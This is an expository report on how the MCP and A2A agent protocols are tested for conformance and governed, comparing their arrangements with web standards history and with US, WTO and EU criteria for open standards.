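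The file lets reviewers see which requirements were left untested. If it lists ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, a reviewer can ask whether those eight are really that hard to test or whether the author gave up early. Carleton (2026), a core maintainer who works at Anthropic, describes the July 2026 revision as the first to require conformance tests in this way. The rule isn't retroactive, so older requirements, such as the range of `costPriority`, can stay untested until a volunteer writes a check.

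If a test and the specification disagree, SEP-2484 treats the test as faulty. This is sensible because a test covers only the inputs its author chose, and the author can misread the rule. If tests took precedence, every SDK would have to copy the misreading. The people who maintain the tests also have no mandate to change the protocol. An SDK programmer who thinks a test is wrong can dispute it, and the core maintainers decide if the two sides can't agree.

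This protection works only if somebody notices that a test is wrong. Whoever writes a proposal will often write both the prototype and the test, and may make the same mistake in each. A programmer on another SDK must then either dispute the test or make a small change to the SDK that restores its perfect score.

The conformance tests are already stricter than the specification in one respect. Under SEP-2484, an SDK that ignores a recommendation (a SHOULD) gets a warning, not a failure. But Model Context Protocol's *AGENTS.md*, the guide for people who write the tests, explains that the automated system treats warnings as failures. The makers of a Tier 1 SDK therefore risk its ranking if they set aside a SHOULD, even though the specification allows them to.

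Under the same guide, anyone who adds a scenario must also supply a deliberately broken program and show that the test catches it. This guards against tests that can never fail, but it doesn't make the suite send more malformed values to real SDKs, so it wouldn't by itself have exposed the gaps that MCPGuard found.

### What tests from outside can't see

The suite runs black-box tests, which exchange messages with a program without inspecting its code. mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*, a page by the developer of an unofficial MCP library, presents the official mapping files for 12 proposals. Its rows add up to 79 requirements with a check, two that still lack one, and 78 exclusions. Eighteen of the exclusions cover rules that later proposals made unnecessary or moved to an extension. Without those 18, the suite tests 79 of 141 requirements, or 56%.

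Some of the remaining exclusions are temporary. For example, the suite couldn't yet test a client that runs a server on the same machine, or the login service that a server relies on. Others are permanent because breaking the rule wouldn't show in the messages a program exchanges with the tester. For example, clients must keep refresh tokens, which they exchange for new access tokens, confidential in storage. Programs must not share saved responses between users with different permissions, and clients should show a meaningful error when registration fails.

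When the suite can't test a requirement directly, it can sometimes test a consequence. For example, a server that needs more information from the user can give the client saved state to return with the answer, and the server must protect that state against tampering. The tester can't see how the server does this, but one check sends back altered state to test whether the server rejects it.

The official suite doesn't test the rule that implementations must validate all inputs and outputs against the schemas that tools declare. The maintainers left it out as too broad to attribute to a particular check. A program such as MCPGuard, which reads the schema and generates a bad value for every field, is better suited to testing such a rule. It can't replace the official suite, because an SDK could validate every field and still return the wrong status code. The maintainers could run both on each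 new release.

### How the SDKs score now

As of late 2026, six of the ten official SDKs are in Tier 1. The table lists each SDK's tier alongside the omissions that Yang and colleagues reported in March.

| SDK | Clauses not implemented, of 275 | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 80 | 1 |
| TypeScript | 82 | 1 |
| Python | 93 | 1 |
| C# | 98 | 1 |
| Java | 106 | 2 |
| Rust | 116 | 1 |
| Kotlin | 147 | 3 |
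| Ruby | 167 | 1 |
| Swift | 170 | 3 |
| PHP | 202 or 211 (the paper gives both) | 3 |

The two columns mostly agree despite coming from different methods and different revisions, which is some reassurance about both. Ruby is the large exception, probably because its programmers did a lot of work between the two measurements. Model Context Protocol's *Ruby SDK 1.0* reports that version 1.0, the first stable release, passed every test for the two 2025 revisions it supported and met the Tier 2 requirements. The SDK reached Tier 1 after adding the July 2026 revision, and Model Context Protocol (2026) gives its score as 100% on both revisions that now count.

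An SDK can be ranked in a low tier even when its server or client support conforms well to the specification. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that the PHP SDK passed all 67 server tests in an official audit in August, but only 10 of 50 client tests. Of the 40 client failures, 38 involved OAuth. The low ranking probably doesn't matter to a developer who wants to offer tools from a PHP website, but it is a serious concern for one who wants to connect a PHP application to protected servers.

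A library can also get a perfect score while failing some assertions. *Conformance evidence*, published with an MCP library for the Elixir programming language, reports that the library passed all 37 scored scenarios for the July revision but failed 30 assertions in the same run. All 30 belong to Tasks, an optional extension that the library doesn't offer, so it is fair to leave them out of the score, though a customer who needs Tasks would still want to see them.

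These scores are for libraries, whereas Arcade's 94% is for the servers people connect to. In September, Carleton presented a hosted version of the tests that lets developers check clients and servers already in use. Dreyer wants to go further and have hosts refuse servers that don't comply, much as browsers first warned about unencrypted websites and later blocked them. A host that did this today would lose most of its tools, so it would also have to begin with warnings, and with a short list of serious failures, such as sending a token to the wrong server.

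## Who decides what an agent protocol says

A conformance test can only enforce rules already in the specification. MCP and A2A both belong to a foundation that describes itself as neutral, but most of the people who write their rules work for companies that sell AI models, cloud services or business software.

Control over a protocol consists of at least four powers. Anthropic held all of them when it released MCP in 2024, but they are now divided among different parties.

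| Power | Who holds it for MCP |
|---|---|
| Owning the name and setting the licence | LF Projects, a company through which the Linux Foundation holds its projects |
| Paying for the work | The maintainers' employers, and the foundation's members through their dues |
| Changing the text | Two lead maintainers and six other core maintainers |
| Shipping the code most people use | The SDK teams, and the companies behind hosts such as Claude and ChatGPT |

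LF Projects has limited control over MCP even though it owns it. According to the project's governance page, contributors keep the copyright in their work and license it to everyone under Apache 2.0. That licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the specification and the SDKs, so a group that disliked the maintainers' decisions could start its own version from the existing work at any time. It would need a new name and would have to persuade the makers of the big hosts to adopt its version.

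### Who can do what in MCP

The maintainers introduced the present system in the summer of 2025. Anyone can propose a change to the specification. Above ordinary contributors there are three ranks with power over the result:

- Maintainers each look after one area, such as an SDK or the documentation. They decide most things there themselves and can merge code.
- Core maintainers vote on proposals for the specification, at meetings every two weeks. By majority vote they can overrule a maintainer, and they appoint and remove maintainers.
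- Lead maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove core maintainers. The project's own term for them is "Benevolent Dictator for Life", borrowed from older open-source projects.

Under the proposal that defines these ranks, Model Context Protocol's founders are appointed leads for life, and others can become leads only by succession. One of the two original leads, Justin Spahr-Summers, is now emeritus. Den Delimarsky, who is not a founder, has since joined David Soria Parra as a lead, presumably in Spahr-Summers's place.

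Core maintainers hold their seats as individuals and keep them when they change jobs. When Delimarsky moved from Microsoft to Anthropic, Microsoft had no right to name a replacement. No rule reserves a seat for Anthropic either, so its share of the seats depends on how many maintainers it employs.

| Person | Role | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| David Soria Parra | Lead | Anthropic |
| Den Delimarsky | Lead | Anthropic |
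| Paul Carleton | Core | Anthropic |
| Peter Alexander | Core | Probably Anthropic |
| Nick Cooper | Core | OpenAI |
| Caitie McCaffrey | Core | Microsoft |
| Clare Liguori | Core | Amazon Web Services (AWS) |
| Kurtis Van Gent | Core | Probably Google |

Six of these affiliations come from first-hand announcements. Model Context Protocol named Delimarsky's and Liguori's employers when it announced their new roles. Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, places Soria Parra and Carleton at Anthropic and Cooper at OpenAI. McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, describes herself as a Microsoft engineer. The other two affiliations are less certain. They are inferred from Alexander's GitHub username, which ends in "-ant" as Soria Parra's does, and from Van Gent's work on Google's MCP software for databases.

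So Anthropic employs both people with a veto and three or four of the eight who vote.

### Changing the rules themselves

Only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment to the governance rules, so the six core maintainers who aren't leads can't put one to a vote even if they all agree. After at least five days for comments, two thirds of the core maintainers have to approve the amendment in a recorded vote. LF Projects has to approve it too. The leads belong to the core group, so an amendment presumably needs six of eight votes. Anthropic's employees would need two or three votes from people at other companies to pass one, and any three core maintainers could block it.

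Soria Parra (2025) wrote and sponsored these rules in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures*. He limited amendment proposals to the leads to prevent constant arguments about governance and to let the people most invested in the project drive changes. He considered letting any maintainer propose amendments but rejected the idea as a risk to stability. He also rejected elections for new leads as slow and disruptive, and a 30-day comment period as excessive.

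These are reasonable choices for a young project that has to move fast. But the leads appoint and remove the people whose votes they need, so on paper they could replace opponents before an amendment came to a vote. The main check on this comes from outside the project, since LF Projects could still refuse the amendment and the other companies would surely notice.

MCP's rules against capture by one company are strongest for the lower ranks. A contributor needs two sponsors from different organisations to become a "member", the rank below maintainer, although one core or lead maintainer can sponsor a candidate alone. Core maintainers only have to "consider" whether their group represents the breadth of MCP's users. AMP, the format for fast mobile pages that Google started, set a firmer goal that no more than a third of its technical committee should come from one employer. It didn't make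 this a condition because it might have been impossible to meet at first. In a group of eight, a limit of a third would allow two people from any one company.

### What the move to the foundation changed

Anthropic gave MCP to the AAIF on 9 December 2025. The AAIF is a "directed fund", meaning the Linux Foundation holds AAIF members' money for a particular purpose. Model Context Protocol (2025) told developers that "for MCP little changes": the same maintainers would make decisions by the same process, and the Linux Foundation would not dictate technical direction. Anthropic said it would keep investing in the protocol and maintaining its core infrastructure.

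The AAIF's governing board decides on budgets, strategic investments, member recruitment and the approval of new projects. Each project keeps full control over its technical direction, so the board can't add or remove MCP features or overrule a lead maintainer. It can, however, decide whether to fund work that its maintainers want.

Companies can buy seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's board. As of April 2026, according to the foundation's *Members* page, a Platinum membership guarantees a seat and costs $350,000 for a company that already belongs to the Linux Foundation. The tier is limited to eight members and is full, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Block, Google, Microsoft, AWS, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Together they account for at least $2.8 million in dues. Gold members pay $200,000 and elect someone to a shared seat. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000, depending on their size,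 and can take part in working groups. Universities, charities and public bodies can join for free but have no vote.

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) counted 305 members in October. Most have no seat on the board, and membership at any level gives a company no vote on MCP's text. A small company with a good proposal can do more to change the text by writing the proposal up, which costs nothing, than by joining.

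The board also appointed a Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member. Its main job is to judge which projects may join the foundation, not to govern the protocols. Under the Agentic AI Foundation's admission rules, a project needs votes from more than half of the whole committee, or at least five of eight, and then the board's approval. The foundation now hosts ten projects, according to its *Projects* page. Besides the protocols, they include goose, an agent that Block started, and AGENTS.md, a format from OpenAI for giving instructions to coding agents.

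Anthropic can no longer move new versions of MCP to a licence that isn't open, as it could when it ran the project alone. In 2023, HashiCorp made such a change to Terraform, a popular tool for managing servers, and other companies had to continue the open version under another name. Under MCP's current rules, the core maintainers can approve exceptions to Apache 2.0, but only for another open licence.

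### From a complaint to a rule

MCP's policy on dropping old features shows how an idea becomes a rule. Before the policy, the maintainers dealt with each feature separately. For example, the March 2025 revision let a client combine several requests in one message, and the June revision removed this twelve weeks later without a warning period. The maintainers labeled other features "deprecated" or "soft-deprecated" with no removal date, and developers kept asking when they would be removed.

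1. On 31 March 2026 the maintainers met in New York. Large implementers complained that supporting every past version for ever was "corrosive tech debt". Somebody suggested supporting each version for a year and then deprecating it for another.
2. The next day the core maintainers agreed that MCP needed a formal deprecation cycle. They left the mechanics for later.
3. On 17 April, Delimarsky (2026), in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy*, proposed the mechanics. He was also the proposal's sponsor, which the rules allow.
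4. The core maintainers approved it, and the proposal became Final.

This proposal only sets a process, so it needed no prototype or conformance tests. The people who met in New York had settled the direction before anyone else could comment on a text. This is common in standards work and often efficient, but a developer who first saw the proposal in April could influence only the details.

Under the policy, a feature is active, deprecated or removed. The maintainers can deprecate a feature if something else has replaced it, if it carries a risk they can't fix, or if too few people use it to justify the work of maintaining it. A proposal to deprecate a feature must explain how developers should migrate, and any replacement must already be available or be added in the same revision.

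The feature must then stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that first marks it as deprecated. Sampling, which lets a server use the client's model, was deprecated in the revision of 28 July 2026, so it can be removed only in a revision released on or after 28 July 2027. The core maintainers can also keep a deprecated feature for years, or restore it through a new proposal. Removing it on schedule doesn't require a second proposal, because the community has already had its chance to object.

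McCaffrey calls the twelve months a guarantee, but there are two exceptions. The core maintainers can shorten the period to 90 days if a feature has a security flaw that can't be fixed and either attackers are exploiting it or somebody has published an advisory about it. An older way of connecting over HTTP got only three months from the date the policy became Final, because its users had already had more than a year's notice.

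For most developers, the larger limit is that the policy covers the specification but not the SDKs' own functions. An SDK team may rename or drop a function on its own schedule. It may also support a feature long after the specification has removed it, so that programs using an older revision keep working. The policy does require top-tier SDKs to mark deprecated features in their next release, and it recommends a warning when a program uses one. Delimarsky reasons that many developers never read the specification and would otherwise learn of a removal when their program broke.

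The policy also does not bind the companies that make hosts. If a host's maker stops supporting sampling next week, server authors can no longer use it in that host, regardless of the date in the specification.

### A2A's company seats

Google launched the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. Eight named companies control the protocol's text through its Technical Steering Committee. As of March 2026, A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* assigns one seat each to Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. Each company appoints an employee to its seat and can replace that person at any time.

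| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Seats belong to | Individuals | Companies |
| Final decision | Two lead maintainers, who can veto anything | A majority on the committee |
| The creator's position | Anthropic employs both leads | Google has one vote of eight |
| Authority on the shape of messages | The TypeScript schema | A file in Protocol Buffers |

Half the committee is a quorum at a meeting, and a majority of those present decides. The committee has eight members, so three companies can settle a question when only four members attend. An online vote without a meeting needs five votes. Google can't settle a question alone or block the others, but it may have more influence in practice because its engineers designed the protocol.

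Company seats also have drawbacks. An excellent engineer at a company outside the eight can't join the committee, and a company that loses interest can keep its vote. The charter addresses this by treating the arrangement as a start-up phase. After 18 months, or at another time it chooses, the committee has to adopt a permanent method of choosing members, such as elections. Counting from June 2025, the 18 months end in late December 2026.

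The committee has more control over the protocol's text than over the code that implements it. According to A2A Protocol's *Extension and Protocol Binding Governance*, an extension becomes official if it has at least one production-quality reference implementation, shows some evidence of adoption or interest, and wins a majority vote. Each SDK team then decides whether to support it, and any SDK that does must leave it off by default. The document also acknowledges that participants may compete with one another and that implementing an extension is optional.

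In August 2026 A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio into the AAIF. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists it as a Growth project, a status that requires wide use in production and, as Surtani (2026) explains, maintainers from more than one organisation. The Linux Foundation had already hosted A2A for over a year, with the same eight companies in charge, though the announcement credits the AAIF with protecting it from "single-vendor constraints". The more visible change is that A2A now sits under the AAIF's board, where Google, Microsoft and AWS hold Platinum seats and the other five companies on A2A's committee do not.

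### HTML and the power to ignore a text

The history of HTML, the language of web pages, shows what happens when an organisation owns a standard's name and text but the companies that write the software disagree.

In the early 2000s the W3C wanted to replace HTML with XHTML 2, a cleaner language that was deliberately incompatible with existing pages. Browser makers had little to gain from it, since their users wanted the existing web to work. At a W3C workshop in 2004, people from Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, and the participants voted the idea down. Engineers from Apple, Mozilla and Opera then started their own group, the WHATWG, and wrote the extensions there.

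The W3C had hundreds of members, a formal process and recognised authority to define HTML, but no major browser adopted its XHTML 2 specification. In 2007 the W3C took the WHATWG's draft as the basis for a new version of HTML, and two years later it gave up on XHTML 2.

The two groups later separated again because the W3C wanted finished, numbered versions, while the WHATWG preferred one text that its editors could correct continuously. For several years they published slightly different HTML standards, and browser programmers mostly worked from the WHATWG's. In May 2019 they signed an agreement that the WHATWG would maintain the only text and the W3C would review and endorse snapshots of it.

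Even the WHATWG's own text had no effect where browsers didn't follow it. Ian Hickson, who edited HTML for many years, said that browser makers had the ultimate veto, because a specification they don't implement is a work of fiction. For years, the WHATWG's HTML standard contained an algorithm that set a heading's level from the sections around it. Web developers could mark every heading as top-level, and the browser was supposed to work out the correct levels. No major browser implemented this for screen readers, so blind users of such pages heard every heading announced as top-level. The editors removed the algorithm in 2022.

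The WHATWG made this veto part of its process by normally requiring a new feature to have the support of at least two browser engines and no strong objection from another. MCP's process requires a working prototype, but no host has to promise to support the feature, so the maintainers can finish a rule that few users ever benefit from. Elicitation took 17 months to reach general availability in Claude, which suggests that host support can lag far behind the specification even when the same company employs the lead maintainers and makes the host.

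The comparison with the web is inexact. A handful of browser engines account for nearly all web use, so their makers could all meet to discuss a standard. MCP has a few large hosts but many servers, and most server authors never take part in meetings. The SDK teams act for these authors in a way that has no close parallel on the web, because most servers won't support a rule if the TypeScript and Python libraries don't.

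### Does a neutral foundation remove vendor control?

The AAIF argues that it does. In Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), it promises that a protocol under open governance "isn't subject to a single vendor's product decisions". Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

1. A foundation owns the protocol, and no vendor does.
2. Whoever owns the protocol controls what its text says.
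3. Within the foundation, no single company can decide alone.
4. Developers and host makers follow the text.
5. Therefore no single vendor controls the protocol.

The claim about ownership is largely true and important. Hayes could charge its rivals for a patented pause in its modem commands because it owned the design. Under Apache 2.0, everyone who contributes to MCP also licenses any of their patents that the contribution would infringe. Someone who never contributed could still hold a relevant patent, and openness has other criteria, which formal standards bodies define differently. But the foundation takes away the simplest method of control, which is changing the terms once everyone depends on the design.

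Owning MCP does not bring control over its text, and this is by design. The foundation promised not to interfere in technical decisions, so its neutrality reveals little about who makes them. Ownership does protect against bad changes to the governance rules, because LF Projects has to approve any change and could refuse one that, for example, gave Anthropic permanent seats. But it does not prevent ordinary protocol decisions that favour one vendor under the existing rules.

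Google cannot decide alone what A2A says, because it has only one of eight votes. Anthropic's employees can together veto anything in MCP, though they need other people's support to pass an amendment. The best defence of this arrangement is that they hold their seats as individuals, are supposed to put the protocol before their employer, and have to explain their decisions in public. Competitors' employees sit in the same meetings and would object loudly to an abuse. The veto may also help keep the design coherent, since two people can refuse features that eight companies might include to please every member.

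That reply relies on character and reputation, which may well be enough for now. It hasn't had a hard test that the public could judge, such as a proposal that helped MCP's users but hurt Anthropic's business, and that the other core maintainers supported.

Nalley, who chairs the AAIF's board and works at AWS, writes that MCP's move to neutral governance made it possible for OpenAI and Anthropic to create MCP Apps together. This is doubtful because the proposal for MCP Apps appeared on 21 November 2025, 18 days before the foundation launched. The companies may already have been planning the foundation, so the prospect of it could have helped. But they also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since developers didn't want to build the same interface twice.

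The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that everyone will follow the specification. The W3C learned with XHTML 2 that they may not. A foundation can't make a company support a feature in its host or stop it from adding requirements. Competition is the main limit on vendors. Server authors want their tools to work in ChatGPT, Claude and Visual Studio Code, so a host with unusual requirements risks losing tools to the others. The foundation supports this competition indirectly, because OpenAI, Google and Microsoft can build on MCP without fearing that Anthropic will withdraw it. Competition limits vendors less if one host becomes so popular that authors write for it first, or if companies bundle the protocol with products that customers can't easily leave.

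## What counts as an open standard

The MCP project describes its protocol as an "open-source standard", but being open source and being a standard often don't go together. A hospital buying software might want to know whether its supplier's competitors can reuse the code, whether they can build a compatible product from the specification alone, whether outsiders had any influence on the specification, or whether following it satisfies a law. A protocol can do well on one of these questions and badly on the rest.

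| | Meaning | An example that lacks something else |
|---|---|---|
| Open source code | Anyone may use, change and share the software | SQLite is in the public domain, but its developers accept almost no code from outsiders |
| Open specification | Anyone may read the text and build from it | Adobe published the PDF format for years while deciding its contents alone |
| Open process | Interested parties can take part in decisions | Engineers from many companies wrote the H.264 video standard, but products that used it needed patent licences |
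| Standard recognised in law | Following the text has a legal effect | European toy safety standards help makers show that they obey the law, but publishers have long charged for the text |

MCP's code and specification are open, and its process is partly open. EU law doesn't recognise it as a standard, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) requires a "standard" to come from a recognised body. The internet's TCP/IP protocols are in a similar position, since the IETF, which maintains them, isn't a recognised body under the regulation.

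### The WTO's six principles

World Trade Organization rules require governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, with some exceptions, but don't identify which standards are relevant. In 2000 a WTO committee agreed on six principles for the bodies that write them. McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström (2018), in *How does the regular work of WTO influence regional trade agreements?*, reproduce the full text, which comes down to this:

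- Transparency: the body announces new work early, publishes what it adopts and leaves time for written comments.
- Openness: relevant bodies from every WTO member can join and take part at each stage, including the vote.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process doesn't favour a particular supplier, country or region.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets real needs without distorting competition, and where possible sets a required performance instead of a design.
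- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating one another's work.
- Development: developing countries get practical help to take part.

The committee doesn't monitor whether anyone follows these principles. ISO, the engineering association IEEE and others declare that they follow them. In later trade talks, some governments wanted the WTO to name the relevant standards bodies. Others objected that this would endorse everything those bodies produced without anyone reviewing it, and the talks lapsed.

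Weiss (2016) concludes that whether a standard is international depends on the process used to develop it, regardless of which body developed it. Under EU law, it depends on the body, and only three qualify: ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the ITU. An IEEE standard could therefore be international for the WTO but not for the EU.

MCP would have trouble meeting the openness principle, because national standards bodies can't join as members and only its core maintainers can vote. The treaty also excludes services, so it might not apply to a hosted MCP server.

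### MCP against the US criteria

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets federal agencies' policy on standards in Circular A-119, revised in 2016. When agencies buy things or write regulations, they must use "voluntary consensus standards" rather than standards the government writes for itself, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A body that produces voluntary consensus standards must have five attributes.

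| Attribute | OMB's definition, in brief | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Interested parties can take part without discrimination, and the procedures are transparent | Met |
| Balance | A broad range of parties is involved, and no single interest dominates decisions | Unmet |
| Due process | Public rules, adequate notice, enough time to review drafts, and a fair way to resolve conflicts | Unclear |
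| Appeals | Somebody impartial hears complaints about procedure | Unmet |
| Consensus | General agreement, after fair consideration of objections | Unclear |

These are judgements about MCP's written rules, and some are debatable.

MCP meets the openness criterion because anyone can write a proposal and the procedure is public. It might have failed under OMB's draft wording, which would have required opportunities to participate "at all stages", because only eight people can vote. OMB dropped that phrase after standards organisations complained that it was a burden.

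Balance is the clearest failure, because Anthropic employs both people who hold a veto. Everyone in the core group also comes from a company that sells AI or cloud services, and hospitals, consumer groups and small developers have no seat. If "interest" means a type of participant rather than a single company, A2A's committee is also unbalanced, since technology companies hold all eight seats.

For due process, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has public rules and keeps records of its decisions, but its governance page sets a minimum comment period only for changes to the governance rules. The project can also use private channels for some communications. Whether an objector gets enough notice of an ordinary proposal depends on how the sponsor handles it.

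Appeals within MCP end with the lead maintainers, and nobody independent hears complaints about them. In the IETF, a participant can appeal a working group's decision to the steering group and then to the Internet Architecture Board.

Consensus is hard to judge from the rules. OMB doesn't require unanimity, so a majority vote could qualify, but only if the voters had dealt fairly with the objections.

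So MCP probably isn't a voluntary consensus standard under the circular, but an agency may still use it. If no suitable consensus standard exists, OMB lets agencies consider other standards that meet their needs and are widely used in the market, as MCP clearly is. Many industry consortia also fall short of some of the five attributes.

The same list matters in antitrust law, because competitors who agree on a technical rule can be accused of collusion. A 2004 US law exempts standards organisations from the rule that lets a court condemn an agreement without weighing its effects. Contreras (2019) describes a lawsuit that the company NSS brought against AMTSO, an anti-malware testing association. AMTSO and its member Symantec invoked the exemption. In June 2019 the US Department of Justice argued that the court shouldn't dismiss the claim, because whether AMTSO had the required attributes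 was a question of fact. The companies behind an agent protocol would face the same question if they were sued, and calling their text an open standard wouldn't settle it.

### The EU's criteria for public purchasing

If a specification from a body that the EU doesn't recognise meets the criteria in Annex II of Regulation 1025/2012, the European Commission can identify it as one that public buyers may refer to in their contracts. The Commission lists compliance with the WTO principles among the requirements. A non-profit membership organisation must have developed the text through an open, transparent and consensus-based process that "did not favour any particular stakeholder", and must guarantee its maintenance "over a long period".

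MCP's weak points here are much the same as under the US list. Its promise to keep a deprecated feature for at least twelve months is useful to developers, but twelve months is short for a government department that signs a ten-year contract.

Unlike the US list, Annex II requires the text to be detailed enough to permit "a variety of competing implementations" that work together. Buyers can't easily check this. The closest evidence under the regulation comes from a separate requirement for market acceptance, which a specification can meet with working products from different vendors, but those products could all use the same SDK. The IETF requires implementations from separate code for its highest level, but none of the three official tests does. A protocol could therefore pass all three even if nobody could implement it from the text alone.

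Recognition can also be awkward to use. The Commission has identified some internet technologies under this procedure, but the Internet Architecture Board pointed out in December 2025 that the decision names 27 technologies and no individual RFCs. Engineers need to know exactly which document a product follows, and it isn't clear whether a public buyer may require a specific one. The board asked the EU to accept all documents from the IETF's process without identifying each one separately.

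### Patents

A developer can infringe a patent without copying any code. Both the US and EU criteria therefore require a licensing policy for patents that anyone implementing the standard must use, but they allow the owner to charge, usually on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. MCP's code and specification are under Apache 2.0, which requires no royalties but doesn't cover the same things as a FRAND commitment.

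| | Apache 2.0 | FRAND terms usual in telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the licence | Each contributor, for patents that the contribution needs | Owners of essential patents who have promised to license them |
| Price | Free | A royalty that the parties negotiate |
| What it covers | The licensed work, including modified copies | Any product that conforms to the standard |
| How a user can lose it | By suing someone for patent infringement over the work | Depends on the contract |

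Suppose a company contributes its patented method for resuming interrupted tasks to the official SDK. A developer who uses the SDK gets a free licence to that patent. If the developer sues another user, claiming that the SDK infringes one of the developer's own patents, the licence ends. This discourages lawsuits among the companies that depend on the code.

Patent cover is less certain for someone who writes a new implementation from the specification. Apache 2.0 grants the right to make, use and sell "the Work", and its drafters had software in mind. The specification is also a licensed work, so building from it could count as using it, but a separate program could also be considered a different work. The Linux Foundation's Community Specification License expressly covers implementations, as does W3C's royalty-free patent policy for web standards. If MCP's patent cover is weaker for independent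 implementations, cautious companies have another reason to build on the SDK. There is no sign so far that anyone has asserted a patent against MCP developers.

FRAND terms avoid that uncertainty because they apply to the standard, no matter who wrote the code. They also reward companies for spending heavily on research, which matters more for radio engineering than for designing JSON messages. But royalties work badly for free software. At the official MCP SDKs' current download rate, a fee of one cent per download would total over $7 million a month.

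Neither arrangement binds a patent owner who stayed out of the project.

### Harmonised standards under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. It describes the requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. These have a special legal effect, which they acquire in four steps:

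1. The Commission asks one or more of the three European standards organisations, CEN, Cenelec and ETSI, to write a standard.
2. The organisation drafts it. Since an amendment in 2022, only representatives of national standards bodies may vote to accept such a request or adopt the result.
3. The Commission checks the standard against the law and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
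4. Companies that follow the standard gain what the European Ombudsman calls a "presumption of conformity": the authorities treat them as complying with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

A specification from the AAIF doesn't go through any of these steps, so it gives no presumption of conformity, however good or widely used it is. Identification under Annex II wouldn't change that, because it only concerns public purchasing. A company can still use MCP in a high-risk system, but it must show by other means that the system complies.

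CEN or ETSI could in principle adopt MCP's text after a request from the Commission, but the presumption of conformity would cover only the requirements of the Act that the text addressed. A message format does very little to address the requirements on risk management or the quality of training data.

The first of these standards is EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk AI. According to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), the Commission announced on 19 October that the Official Journal had published the reference to it. The Commission had requested standards for the Act in May 2023, almost three and a half years earlier.

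The legal deadlines have moved as well. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the dates under Regulation 2026/1744:

| Obligation | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026, with no delay |
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, after a delay of 16 months |
| Requirements for the remaining high-risk systems, mainly AI built into regulated products | August 2028 |

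The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. The Commission proposed the delay partly because the standards weren't ready.

Formal status doesn't guarantee an open process either. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the work of the bodies that develop these standards more transparent. MCP developers can read the argument behind a proposed change on the web, while people affected by a high-risk AI system may find it harder to learn how a European committee settled on the rule that protects them.

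### Agent protocols at the formal bodies

Companies often announce that a protocol is "at the IETF" or "at W3C", which may mean only that somebody has uploaded a draft. Document names help tell a proposal from a finished standard.

| Body | Adopted document | Earlier stage or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| IETF | An RFC on the standards track | An Internet-Draft |
| W3C | A Recommendation | A Community Group report |
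| ITU-T, the ITU's standards arm | A Recommendation in force | A work item in a study group |
| ETSI | A published European Standard or Technical Specification | A work item or draft |
| ISO/IEC | An International Standard | A committee draft |
| NIST, the US standards institute | A final publication | A concept paper or request for comments |
| China's national system | A GB (mandatory) or GB/T (voluntary) standard | A draft for comment |

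Engineers have submitted many drafts about agents to the IETF, including the *Multi-Provider Inference API* draft on OpenAI's interface. An Internet-Draft has no official standing and expires after six months unless it is renewed. MCP does rely on finished IETF work. Its messages travel over HTTP, and its login rules build on OAuth and on RFC 9728, a 2025 document that defines how a server publishes the address of its authorization service.

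Anyone can join a W3C Community Group without paying for W3C membership, and the group's reports aren't W3C standards. W3C has had a Community Group on agent protocols since 2025, which developers of ANP, an agent protocol that began in China, helped to start. In February 2026, another Community Group published a draft of WebMCP, which would let a web page offer tools to an agent in the browser. Engineers from Google and Microsoft edited the draft.

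The AI Agent Standards Initiative that NIST announced in February 2026 was a programme to encourage industry-led standards and research on agent security and identity, not a protocol. ISO/IEC 42001 is a finished standard for how an organisation manages AI, and ETSI's EN 304 223 is a finished standard for how it secures AI systems. Neither defines the messages that agents exchange, so a supplier could conform to both and still have an agent that can't communicate with other suppliers' agents.

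### Process and speed

MCP went through five revisions in the 20 months to July 2026. A European standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). At that pace, a standard begun when MCP was released would appear in November 2030.

In October the Commission proposed a new regulation that would cut the average to four years. It would also make wider use of outside specifications and let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe and expects open source communities to benefit significantly. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small-business groups support the aims but want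 stronger representation. Parliament and the EU's governments still have to agree, so the 2012 rules remain in force.

The best-known contest between a formal standards process and a faster one was between OSI and TCP/IP. ISO began work on OSI, a complete family of network protocols, in 1977, and governments backed it. From August 1990 the US government required its agencies to buy OSI products for new networks, but TCP/IP was already in wide use. The University of California at Berkeley had included an implementation of TCP/IP in its 1983 version of Unix, and many companies built on that code. The US government dropped its OSI requirement in 1995.

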